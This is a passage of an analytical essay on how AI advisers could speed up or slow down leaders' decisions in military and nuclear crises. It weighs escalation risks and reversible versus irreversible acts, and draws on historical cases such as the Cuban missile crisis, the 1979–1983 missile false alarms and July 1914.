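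No nuclear war has tested the theory, and historians still argue about how far the timetables drove the decisions of 1914. The theory also assumes that leaders compare losses, but a panicking leader might strike at a far lower p than the formula gives. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* disputes the assumption and lists AI among the developments that could increase time pressure and misperception. Schelling admitted that some danger can make people careful, as passengers sit stiller in a canoe than in a rowing boat.

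AI can affect both sides of the inequality. A false report or an alarming forecast raises p. Better surveillance raises B if it makes a leader doubt that her forces would survive. A World Economic Forum article (2018) warns that a government in that position would rush to find another way to restore the balance. A slower procedure can correct p, but it can't change B, which depends on where the weapons are.

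### Software failures and frightened people

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have traced how a software error could lead to a decision to escalate. They argue that systems that learn from data always have some chance of behaving unexpectedly, and that fixing one weakness often makes another worse. They expect such systems to increasingly shape how leaders see a crisis and judge their adversary. Leaders in a crisis are already under pressure, they add, and may act on an error they would have dismissed in peacetime. The researchers conclude that governments should limit what AI does in these decisions and plan for its failures.

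CSET describes three ways a failure could lead to escalation. First, an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an enemy's AI, could have effects that nobody planned, such as when an intrusion meant to blind one radar disables a rival's nuclear warning system. Second, a badly trained or misused system could give false information to people who then deliberately act on it. Third, a government that discovers tampering with a system it relies on can no longer be sure that its weapons would work or survive, and if war already seems close, it may decide to strike while it can.

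More time helps most against false information. In the real case of the report about the Chinese ship, a late check was enough to stop the boarding. Time helps less reliably after tampering, which raises B in Schelling's terms. Engineers need hours or days to find out how far the damage goes, and a leader who no longer trusts her own forces may feel that she cannot wait that long.

Long experience with machine learning supports the technical premise. The claim that failures of this kind would push a government into escalation is inferred from scenarios, and one near miss partly supports it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives a reason to take the claim seriously, because it points out that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A system may learn over several years what normal shipping and radio traffic look like. In a crisis, both sides move ships, disperse aircraft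 and change their radio habits within a day, so almost everything looks abnormal. A low error rate in peacetime testing is therefore weak evidence of how well the system will work in a crisis, when a president will need it most.

CSET's remedies mostly take effect before a crisis begins. It recommends that developers build in measures of confidence and ways to detect tampering, and that governments give AI narrow questions and leave others, such as what an adversary intends, to people. It also recommends that senior officials take part in testing so that they can recognise failures. None of this would slow a president's decision during a crisis, but it takes time beforehand, and the Pentagon's aim of using new models within 30 days of release leaves very little.

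### Advice that takes over the judgement

An AI adviser could also do harm without malfunctioning. People under stress make well-known mistakes, such as seeing only the evidence they expect, and software seems to offer a way to avoid them. If planners come to believe that it does, they will hand over tasks that depend on critical thinking, intuition and a sense of how the adversary sees things. A leader needs these abilities to notice an offer hidden in a hostile statement, and without them crises would become more dangerous even though a person still signs every order.

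The conclusion depends on the word "suppose", and it does not follow if planners treat the software as one fallible source among several. A slower procedure helps if it gives the neglected work back to people, for example by having a diplomat write a separate assessment before seeing the machine's. Delay also helps guard against deception by outsiders. A terrorist group or a state's proxies could circulate a forged video of troops crossing a border, and two governments that reacted within minutes would be fighting over a troop movement that never happened.

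Generative AI can also mix two tasks that intelligence staff have usually kept separate. Forecasting uses data to estimate how likely something is in the near future. Foresight means imagining several futures, including improbable ones, so that the government is prepared for surprises. A chatbot might write a vivid account of a Chinese missile strike and give it a 15 percent probability in the same paragraph, and a tired reader may forget that the scenario was hypothetical.

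Repetition could make this worse, because officials who read about nuclear use in every simulation may begin to plan for it as a normal event. The software may also turn an ambiguous act into a confident statement about the enemy's intentions. In June 2025 Iran answered American strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, and calibrated the attack so that nobody was hurt. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but a program that counted missiles might have recorded an escalation. A forecast could also help cause the event it predicts. If one government raises its alert level because its software predicts an attack, the other government's software may classify the alert as preparation for an attack. The second government's response would then seem to confirm the original forecast.

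The loop is Schelling's mutual alarm, with machines estimating p. A pause can break it by giving someone time to ask the other government what it is doing. For now, though, the argument is mostly inferred from what psychologists and historians know about human judgement, and applied to situations that have not yet occurred. How AI models behave in simulated crises is a separate question. The Qatar example is also weaker than it looks, because a language model that had read the diplomatic messages as well as the missile tracks might have recognised the restraint.

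### When the forecast is right

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026), a lecturer in military ethics, raises an objection that would apply even if a forecast were accurate. The paper examines two tests from the just war tradition, a long-running body of thought about when fighting is morally permissible. The first is whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success. The second is how likely limited strikes are to escalate. Both tests seem well suited to software that calculates probabilities.

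Renic thinks this appearance is misleading. For Ukraine, success might mean recovering Crimea, recovering what Russia has taken since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Because wars differ so much in what counts as success, a program has few comparable past cases. Morale, will and luck also affect the result and are hard to measure. He thinks the most serious problem is that a percentage draws attention to the question it answers and away from what the war is for. He concludes that leaders need a "tragic sensibility", meaning they should accept that foresight has limits, that uncertainty will remain and that ambition is dangerous. Their procedures should therefore keep some "slack", or room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He compares over-optimised decisions to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had no spare capacity.

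Renic's historical evidence concerns decisions people made without AI. In 2011 a program would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would beat Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, but the country fell apart afterwards. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and misjudged how long their opponents would keep fighting. Renic infers from such cases that AI would make leaders worse at asking what a war is for. He admits that human judgement has a dismal record, and that software free of rage or panic might sometimes help.

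The same cases also show the limits of slack. American presidents had years to think about Vietnam, and AI played no part when NATO governments overlooked the aftermath in Libya. Extra time gives officials a chance to ask awkward questions, but someone must still be willing to ask them. Renic makes a more practical point about action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive, even when standing still would work as well. A screen of ranked options may have a similar effect on officials, particularly if "wait" is not among them.

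### What an opponent can do with the delay

The most familiar objection to slowing down is that delay looks weak. The Chinese lull in Korea may have been a deliberate pause, but MacArthur took it for hesitation and marched on. During the recent war with Iran, President Trump announced a five-day halt to threatened strikes on Iranian energy sites, and The Statesman's *Tactical Pause* interpreted it as a sign of the limits of brinkmanship. A newspaper's interpretation doesn't show what Tehran thought, but a leader who pauses has to expect such interpretations.

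An experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gives the objection some indirect support. According to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, they asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system would respond to any intervention. With the automated threat, citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position. The experiment compared a threat that leaders could still withdraw with an automated one, so it did not test the effect of a leader taking a day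 to check a report. But it suggests that opponents discount a threat slightly when somebody can still reconsider it.

The ability to reconsider also lets a leader credibly promise to stop, and Schelling thought coercion failed without such an assurance. George's third requirement addresses the rest of the problem by combining the pause with visible resolve. A president can state her demand publicly, move forces into place and set a deadline for a reply. These steps usually carry risk. Schelling observed that a show of strength that requires no sacrifice impresses nobody, and that "the impressive demonstrations are probably the dangerous ones".

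Delay may also let an opponent finish what he has started. If Chinese troops landed on one of Taiwan's outlying islands on Monday, a pause until Thursday would give them three days to dig in, and Taiwan or the United States would then have to start a battle to remove them. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling discussed a similar difficulty for Israel. The frontier was close, hard ground and clear weather favoured a quick attack, and the army was mostly reservists. Mobilising them took so much of the workforce that Israel could not stay mobilised for long, so once they had assembled, its leaders had to choose between striking early and negotiating with time running out.

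A general rule of waiting is plainly bad advice when an adversary is seizing land quickly. George proposed only pauses between steps, which assumes that there are steps. The length of a pause should also depend on its purpose. Staff can confirm within an hour or two that troops have landed, by looking at fresh images and telephoning people on the island. Learning whether Beijing would withdraw in return for something may take days. A president can insist on confirming the landing before she reinforces the island, and leave the question of a withdrawal until she is considering an attack on the mainland.

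The most serious objection is that delay can expose a country's forces to attack. Schelling himself wrote that a government that waits after a missile warning is "risking a dead retaliatory system if the alarm was real". He added in *Arms and Influence* that an enemy who knows about the habit of waiting may be less afraid to attack. He proposed spending money on forces that can survive an attack, even though the same money could buy better warning. The United States has had such forces for decades, but a state with a few missiles at known sites does not, and no change of procedure will hide those missiles. Its leaders may reasonably refuse to adopt a rule of waiting that carries a real chance of losing them all.

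### Acts that a leader can take back

Most of these objections are weaker if a government delays only some acts. An act is reversible here if leaders can undo most of its effects after learning that the reason for it was false. Sending aircraft towards the Chinese ship was reversible, and commanders called off the operation when they learned of the mistake. Boarding the ship would have been much harder to undo, because China would have had to decide how to respond before anyone in Washington could apologise. Launching a missile cannot be undone at all.

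A government can act quickly on an AI adviser's report when the step is reversible, and require a check before any step that is not. The report may be false, and checking it takes hours. If the government acts at once and discovers a mistake that evening, it can undo a reversible step with some wasted fuel and some embarrassment, but it is too late to undo an irreversible one. Acting quickly on reversible steps also answers much of the worry that delay will look weak or lose ground.

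In practice, reversible and irreversible acts are harder to separate, as Schelling's examples show. Some acts are reversible only for a while. Bombers that take off during an alarm can turn back, but they return short of fuel, with tired crews, and are easier to destroy than before they left. Some early missiles could not stay fuelled indefinitely, so preparing one as a precaution created a deadline for using it. An opponent may also fail to see that a step is reversible. In 1914 Russia could mobilise against Austria alone, which would not threaten Germany, but its army could not then convert that partial mobilisation into a full one. Full mobilisation protected Russia against Germany but looked to Germany like the start of an attack.

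Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, as the island example shows. Leaders therefore have to compare these with the irreversible consequences of acting, and ask whether they will learn anything useful while they wait. If no new information is coming and the opponent has stopped answering messages, waiting another day achieves little.

The president facing a blockade of Taiwan could order the naval escort to sail tonight, but forbid it to enter the blockaded waters without a second order. Her staff could use the voyage to find out which reports the AI's recommendation was based on, and she could tell Beijing exactly what the ships' orders were. Chinese commanders would still see American warships coming towards them, and she would have to persuade them that the ships might turn round.

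## The case that AI advisers can give leaders more time

How much the president's staff can check while the escort sails towards Taiwan depends partly on how fast they work. Some writers on military AI therefore argue that governments don't have to choose between speed and deliberation, because if software sorts and compares information quickly, people can spend longer on everything else.

The argument is a matter of subtraction. Let D be the decision time, G the time staff spend gathering and analysing information, and X the time an order takes to reach the forces and take effect. The leader's time for thinking is then

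T = D − G − X

Suppose a missile warning leaves twenty minutes to respond, the analysis takes twelve, and issuing the order takes four. The leader has four minutes to think. If software shortens the analysis by ten minutes and the deadline doesn't change, she has fourteen. In a three-week blockade, ten minutes would make no difference, but the software might save staff days of reading.

The gain shrinks if somebody has to check the software's answer. Six minutes of checking would leave the leader with four extra minutes instead of ten. She gains nothing if the opponent speeds up too and the deadline comes ten minutes sooner.

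### Faster machinery, slower decisions

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect that automation, if used well, would give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis by processing information quickly, reducing false alarms and transmitting orders reliably. They mostly mean older software that follows if-then rules written by experts, such as an airliner's autopilot. At the time, they considered machine learning too easy to fool for nuclear operations.

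They argue that a quicker launch procedure (a smaller X) lets a leader wait longer before deciding, because an order that takes a long time to carry out has to be given early. But a shorter procedure also has fewer steps at which somebody could notice a mistake.

Russia and the United States seem to have made this trade after the Cold War, when they stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. The United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean instead. Horowitz and colleagues think both governments were comfortable with the change partly because automation let them restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly reverted to their wartime targets if they took off without a flight plan, so one launched by accident would still have headed for the United States.

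Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", may also have been meant to let leaders wait before deciding whether to launch. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the system would test its link to the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, from about 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers said that the system existed to calm their own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. However, accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said it never entered service.

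### Ruling out a false alarm

Current work on AI in early warning mostly aims to make analysis faster. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors could be especially useful, because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

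*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" for now to planning, intelligence analysis and operations.

A false alarm from 1979 shows what such software might miss. That November, a training tape somehow ended up in an operational American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, thinks an AI system that combined all this data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because the speeds and signatures would all have matched (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Somebody had to check something other than the sensor data to recognise the mistake, and a leader who already had a quick, confident but wrong answer might not have asked anyone to do that.

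Developers can also learn from past launches what a missile looks like, but they have no such record for a government's decision to attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that no data exist on reliable signs of an imminent pre-emptive nuclear strike. A country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to respond to a strike it fears. AI can therefore plausibly save time in deciding whether an object is a missile, but much less time in deciding whether the other government wants a war.

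An adviser may even convince leaders that they have less time than they do. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when only a first strike could prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted what their leaders already believed about American intentions, so the program's assessments reinforced that belief and made the deadline for a first strike look closer. In 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that the exercise was the start of an attack.

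The wording of a software warning also affects how people respond to it. When a Soviet system falsely reported five American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw the words "launch" and "missile strike" on his screen, although the satellites had measured only flashes. Horowitz and colleagues note that if the screen had shown "flash" instead, Petrov would have needed more time to interpret it himself but would have been less likely to defer to the machine.

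Lin therefore wants governments to judge each use of AI separately. He calls its use in the launch decision itself absurd, and its use in a word processor that completes people's words uncontroversial. Between them he places tasks such as predicting when missile parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's route, combining sensor data and giving commanders options. He considers a use less risky if:

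- little is at stake;
- businesses are already pursuing it;
- people have time to review the output;
- there are clear criteria for judging it;
- operators can isolate a failure and limit its effects.

Peacetime route planning does fairly well on this list, but missile warning does badly. This is a problem for the argument that AI advisers give leaders more time, because extra minutes matter most when nobody has time to review the software's work.

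Lin also imagines software that does everything from reading the sensors to making a confident recommendation. The leader would have nearly all of the decision time to herself, but she would have very little to think about because her only information would come from the software.

### What happened when experts got an AI assistant

In a political crisis, staff do have time to review the software's output, but the review may take more time than the software saves. Chivvis and Kavanagh explored this with a Taiwan blockade scenario they designed. They brought together experts on technology and on the region and discussed how AI would affect the speed of decisions, misperception, groupthink and the balance of power between government departments. They concluded that AI could well slow decisions down.

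One reason was that software that sorts data also produces more of it. The experts asked for the reasons behind the assistant's recommendations and wanted to compare those recommendations with the opinions of the human specialists at the table. The assistant added one more opinion to the discussion, and the group had to be persuaded to trust it, as with any other.

AI used by others slowed decisions further. The experts considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Staff would need time to prove it was fake, and members of Congress might demand a tougher response in the meantime. The proof might also come too late to calm the public, so the US president would have more to analyse and less time to act.

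In another part of the scenario, American intelligence indicated that China had given an AI system a central role in its decisions and removed people from the process. The experts struggled to interpret Chinese moves because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had made them. An aggressive step might be intended or the result of a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials to assume it was intended, which would make escalation more likely. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which an adversary's weapon killed Americans by accident. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

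The delay may be worthwhile if it improves the discussion. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI assistant could propose unfamiliar options and argue against the group's favourite. This could stop officials from fixing on the first plan they heard, or the most recent. Comparing more options would take time, but it might reduce the groupthink that often affects people in a hurry.

The same assistant could make groupthink worse if officials trusted it too much. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst who disagreed might keep quiet, especially as the deadline approached. Bureaucratic power could add to the effect, since the departments with the most money will probably build the best systems. A Defense Department assistant may give different advice from one built by diplomats.

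The workshop was a discussion among experts, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how many hours an assistant would add or save. The system was also imaginary, so the participants had no practice using it. Officials who had practised with a real one might need to ask far fewer questions, and Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training partly for this reason. Training in a quiet month could then save hours in a crisis. But practice helps only while officials keep using a system they know, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models makes that less likely.

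### Plans, sleep and forecasts

A president who asks what the armed forces can do about a blockade depends on the judgement of senior commanders. For a 2022 study, Sjøgren interviewed 30 former and current NATO commanders and senior staff officers. He concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Experienced people can often see at once what matters, but their intuition is reliable only in the kinds of situation they have practised.

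Commanders may drop alternatives when time is short. A 2023 US Army handbook advises that if time is extremely limited, a commander can have the staff develop a single course of action. Software could make this less necessary by comparing many possible plans against the terrain, the weather, the available forces and the civilians in the area, then giving the commander a short ranked list. Diagrams could help the commander picture how a manoeuvre would unfold.

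Tired people judge badly, and commanders in long operations start leaving important points out of their guidance. The advisers who met in the White House on 12 September 2001 had barely slept. A watch that tracks sleep and heart rate could warn a general that he is unfit to advise. Software that lets his staff finish at midnight instead of four in the morning could give them all time to sleep. Sleep may be one of the better uses of those four hours, although few strategists count it as deliberation.

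Much of the data for such tools already exists, since satellites record the terrain and armies know what equipment they own. They know much less about what an opponent wants. A tool may rank a plan first because of excellent data about roads and a poor guess about Beijing's intentions, and the ranking will not show that one was less reliable than the other.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, also proposes using an AI model to estimate how China might respond to different American attacks. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, their presumed aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance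 that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20 percent chance that it does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and people would still make the decision. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a similar role for several specialised models, which would separately map how a war might escalate, how the adversary perceives it and how it could be ended. Such models could give staff a first comparison of a dozen strike options in an afternoon, while working through them by hand might take days.

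Peters writes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. His case depends on that condition, which is hard to test because there is no record of China's responses to such attacks. The two nuclear outcomes in his example add up to 12 percent. Before approving the attack, a president would want to know whether the true figure was closer to 3 or 30 percent. Her advisers could spend a week arguing about an estimate that the software would produce in seconds. They might save more time by ignoring the percentages and checking the list of responses for any they had overlooked.

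### Why saved time may not reach the hard questions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay explains why some military tasks are much harder for AI than others. He argues that today's AI automates prediction, which means using stored information to fill in missing information. A good decision also needs suitable data and a judgement about what matters. A forecasting program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

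Successful commercial AI systems have plenty of data and an agreed definition of success. These conditions are harder to meet in war, because wars are rare, enemies deceive each other, and members of the same government disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay adds that machine learning works best when circumstances change slowly, a condition that AI would undermine if it made war faster.

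He also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field. They would have no time to do that during a nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes, so software for the shortest crises would have to work correctly the first time it was used in a real one.

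Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in the parts of military work that resemble a peacetime office, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. The bombing of Iran is evidence against his claim that war at machine speed is always ten years away, because software greatly accelerated the air campaign. But matching thousands of targets with munitions is repetitive work, the kind he thought machines could do. His argument holds up better for the president's work, because an AI adviser may get through the ship manifests by noon but can't settle whether Taiwan's trade is worth risking a war with China.

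Lindsay also concludes that AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less". People have to find the data, repair the systems and decide what to predict, and they have to repeat this work when the enemy changes tactics. A government that dismisses staff because software has taken over some of their work may lose the people who keep the software useful.

### Who gets the saved time

Even when AI saves time, leaders may not get that time. In the war with Iran, American forces were under no pressure from a faster opponent, yet they used the hours that Maven saved to strike more targets sooner rather than to check them for longer.

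Nuclear planners may be tempted to do the same. Peters quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. He also quotes John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, who thinks the risks of "significantly accelerating nuclear decision timelines" probably outweigh the benefits. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* claims that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. But it is an opinion piece, and Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities suggests that the United States, at least, puts less priority on speed.

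A government's fears also affect how it uses the time AI saves. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China was investing in AI partly so that its troops could respond sooner. Leaders who expect to lose their missiles will probably use ten saved minutes to launch them. Horowitz similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. Rivals can also take away the saved time. Horowitz and colleagues observe that faster reactions may give leaders more time when one side has them, but do harm when both sides do.

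Staff cuts are harder to connect with AI. The National Security Council has lost more than half its staff, but nobody has reported that software was the reason. The Maven exercises show how AI could lead to such cuts, since about 20 people did work that had once taken more than 2,000. An army could assign a few hundred of the others to check the results, but a headquarters that has learned to manage with 20 will have trouble justifying the checkers in its next budget.

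Intelligence officials told CNN about pressure for faster reports, which is some evidence of higher expectations. This evidence concerns analysts rather than presidents, but a president who has seen a chatbot answer in ten seconds may well lose patience with a staff that asks for two days.

Most of the evidence that governments can keep the time they save predates current software. Russia and the United States used rapid retargeting to make their missiles safer in peacetime, and the Soviet Union may have built Perimeter so that its leaders could wait. In both cases officials decided in advance how they would use the speed. Palantir's new checking function for Maven is a small, current example. None of these cases shows a president using hours saved by AI to hold a longer discussion.

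Whether an AI adviser gives the president more time to think may depend largely on how she sets the deadline. Suppose she decides on Monday morning that she will make her decision on the escort at eight on Tuesday morning, however long the analysis takes. If the AI adviser helps her staff finish at four on Monday afternoon instead of midnight, they have eight more hours to call the people who collected the reports, argue about the options and get some sleep. If she instead plans to decide as soon as the analysis is ready, she will decide eight hours earlier and have no more time to think than before.

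## Does more time lead to better crisis decisions?

Eight extra hours before deciding on the escort are worth having only if they are likely to improve the president's decision. Researchers can't test this on real governments, so the evidence comes from past crises, nearly all of which unfolded without AI. That evidence is mixed. In 1962, four days of argument moved President Kennedy away from a dangerous plan, but in 1914 Europe's governments went to war despite having five weeks to decide.

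### From air strike to blockade in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of extra time leading to a better decision. On 16 October 1962 the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, told Kennedy that the Soviet missiles could be operational within two weeks, according to a transcript at the JFK Library. Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so Kennedy could argue with his advisers in secret for several days.

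The first proposals came quickly. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and his deputy outlined three courses of action (diplomacy, a blockade and an attack) in the 40 minutes before that evening's meeting. Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a larger attack and preferred doing nothing to striking only the medium-range missiles.

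The next day Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, returned from the White House and reported that nobody there had a hard position, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*. The notes were made in 1976 from transcripts that apparently no longer exist. The advisers also believed that a blockade would require a declaration of war, which made it look much less moderate.

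On 19 October the Joint Chiefs settled on a surprise attack on "comprehensive targets", with two hours' notice to the British prime minister, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. The History News Network reports that Kennedy told them that bombing Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", and that America's allies would blame him for losing the city.

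By 20 October Kennedy had chosen a blockade, with an air strike ready for early the following week. The administration would seek approval from the Organization of American States instead of declaring war. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* list two reasons for the blockade: it would avoid "a Pearl Harbor on the American record" and protect allies who were unprepared for retaliation. McNamara also cited a new intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through, according to minutes at the JFK Library.

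Kennedy kept checking his decision after he had made it. On 21 October he asked what an air strike could achieve. Taylor said it could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60 percent of those on the island, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On those figures, the first strike would have left at least 46 percent of the missiles intact. The officers and McNamara said that more strikes and then an invasion would have to follow.

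The four days gave officials time to remove a legal obstacle to the milder option, obtain an estimate of how Moscow would respond to it, and consider Berlin as well as Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later argued in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been far riskier. He had taken part and had reputations to protect, but the shift in the records supports his claim.

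While he deliberated, Kennedy probably also lost any chance he might have had to destroy the missiles before any of them could be used. By 21 October the CIA estimated that eight to twelve were already operational and could fire with a few hours' notice.

More time did not give Kennedy all the facts, either. On 27 October, after eleven days of deliberation, the Joint Chiefs recommended attacking within 36 hours, still unaware that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. There were already 162 of them on the island, according to a participant's account in Time.

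### Six minutes to check a missile attack

False alarms show what leaders and their staff can do with far less time. In the American false alarm of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a simulated attack of more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, explained to President Carter how officers had found the mistake.

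The sensors sent some of their data directly to other command posts as well as to NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that this data did not match the warning. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Senior officers held an emergency conference and judged the warning false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

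Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip made NORAD's messages report missiles at random, by putting a 2 where there should have been a zero. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the command posts decided that the data were false, for three reasons that Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, set out for the Senate:

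- the sensors showed no missiles;
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack;
- different command posts were seeing different numbers.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounted that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at home at three in the morning to report an attack. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide, but he waited for a second call to confirm the launch. In that call, the reported number of missiles rose to 2,200. A minute before he meant to wake Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm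 began at 2:26 a.m., while Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

The best-known false alarm occurred early on 26 September 1983, when a computer at the Soviet command centre for warning satellites reported an American missile launch. It then reported four more and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, doubted the alert and looked for visual confirmation of the launches. Radar operators told him that they saw no missiles, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He also thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system had flaws. In under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

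Petrov later put his odds of being right at 50-50, and he became sure only after 23 minutes without an explosion. His instructions were to rely on the computer, and he thought that another officer on the same shift would have passed the alarm on.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts claim. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that Soviet procedure did not call for launching missiles on a warning alone. If the leadership had believed an alarm, it could have sent a preliminary command that allowed the forces to receive a launch order. It would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. Petrov's superiors would also have assessed the alarm before it reached the leadership, though he had to decide without knowing what they would conclude.

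In all of these cases time was short, but somebody could consult a source that the fault had not affected. In 1979, officers learned more in one minute from the satellites than they would have from studying NORAD's display for six hours. The American military drew a similar conclusion. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data.

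### Five weeks in 1914

Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, was assassinated on 28 June 1914, and Britain entered the First World War 37 days later, on 4 August. More time does not by itself lead to better decisions, since Europe's governments had longer than Kennedy had in the 13-day Cuban missile crisis and still did worse.

Austria-Hungary had most of that time. Its leaders suspected Serbia's government and sent an official, Friedrich von Wiesner, to examine the evidence in Sarajevo. On 13 July he reported that he had found nothing to show that the Serbian government was involved in the plot. Germany had already promised its support, and Austria-Hungary's leaders kept drafting an ultimatum they expected Serbia to reject. They waited until 23 July to deliver it, partly so that the French president would have left Russia and the two allies could not easily confer.

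Austria-Hungary had used the preceding weeks to prepare for war, but its ultimatum gave Serbia only 48 hours to answer. Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to halt its mobilisation. The other governments had less than two weeks between the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum and a general war, and they spent much of that time responding to one another's deadlines.

More time might have helped at the end of the July 1914 crisis. On 28 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's conciliatory reply and wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Historians disagree about whether his government would have backed down if he had read the reply sooner, because some of his generals and ministers were willing to risk a larger war.

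The American political scientist Ole Holsti studied how time pressure affected leaders in a crisis. For *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) and earlier articles, he and his colleagues at Stanford coded the statements in documents that European leaders wrote in the summer of 1914. As the crisis grew worse, the leaders wrote more about the shortage of time. They increasingly described their own options as closed while believing that their opponents still had choices. If leaders on both sides think this way, each expects the other to concede and neither does.

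Holsti compared these leaders with Kennedy's advisers, who tried to give both themselves and Khrushchev more time. He also cited psychological research that found people under severe stress consider fewer alternatives and think less about long-term consequences. A little pressure can sharpen attention, so his work does not imply that the slowest procedure is always best.

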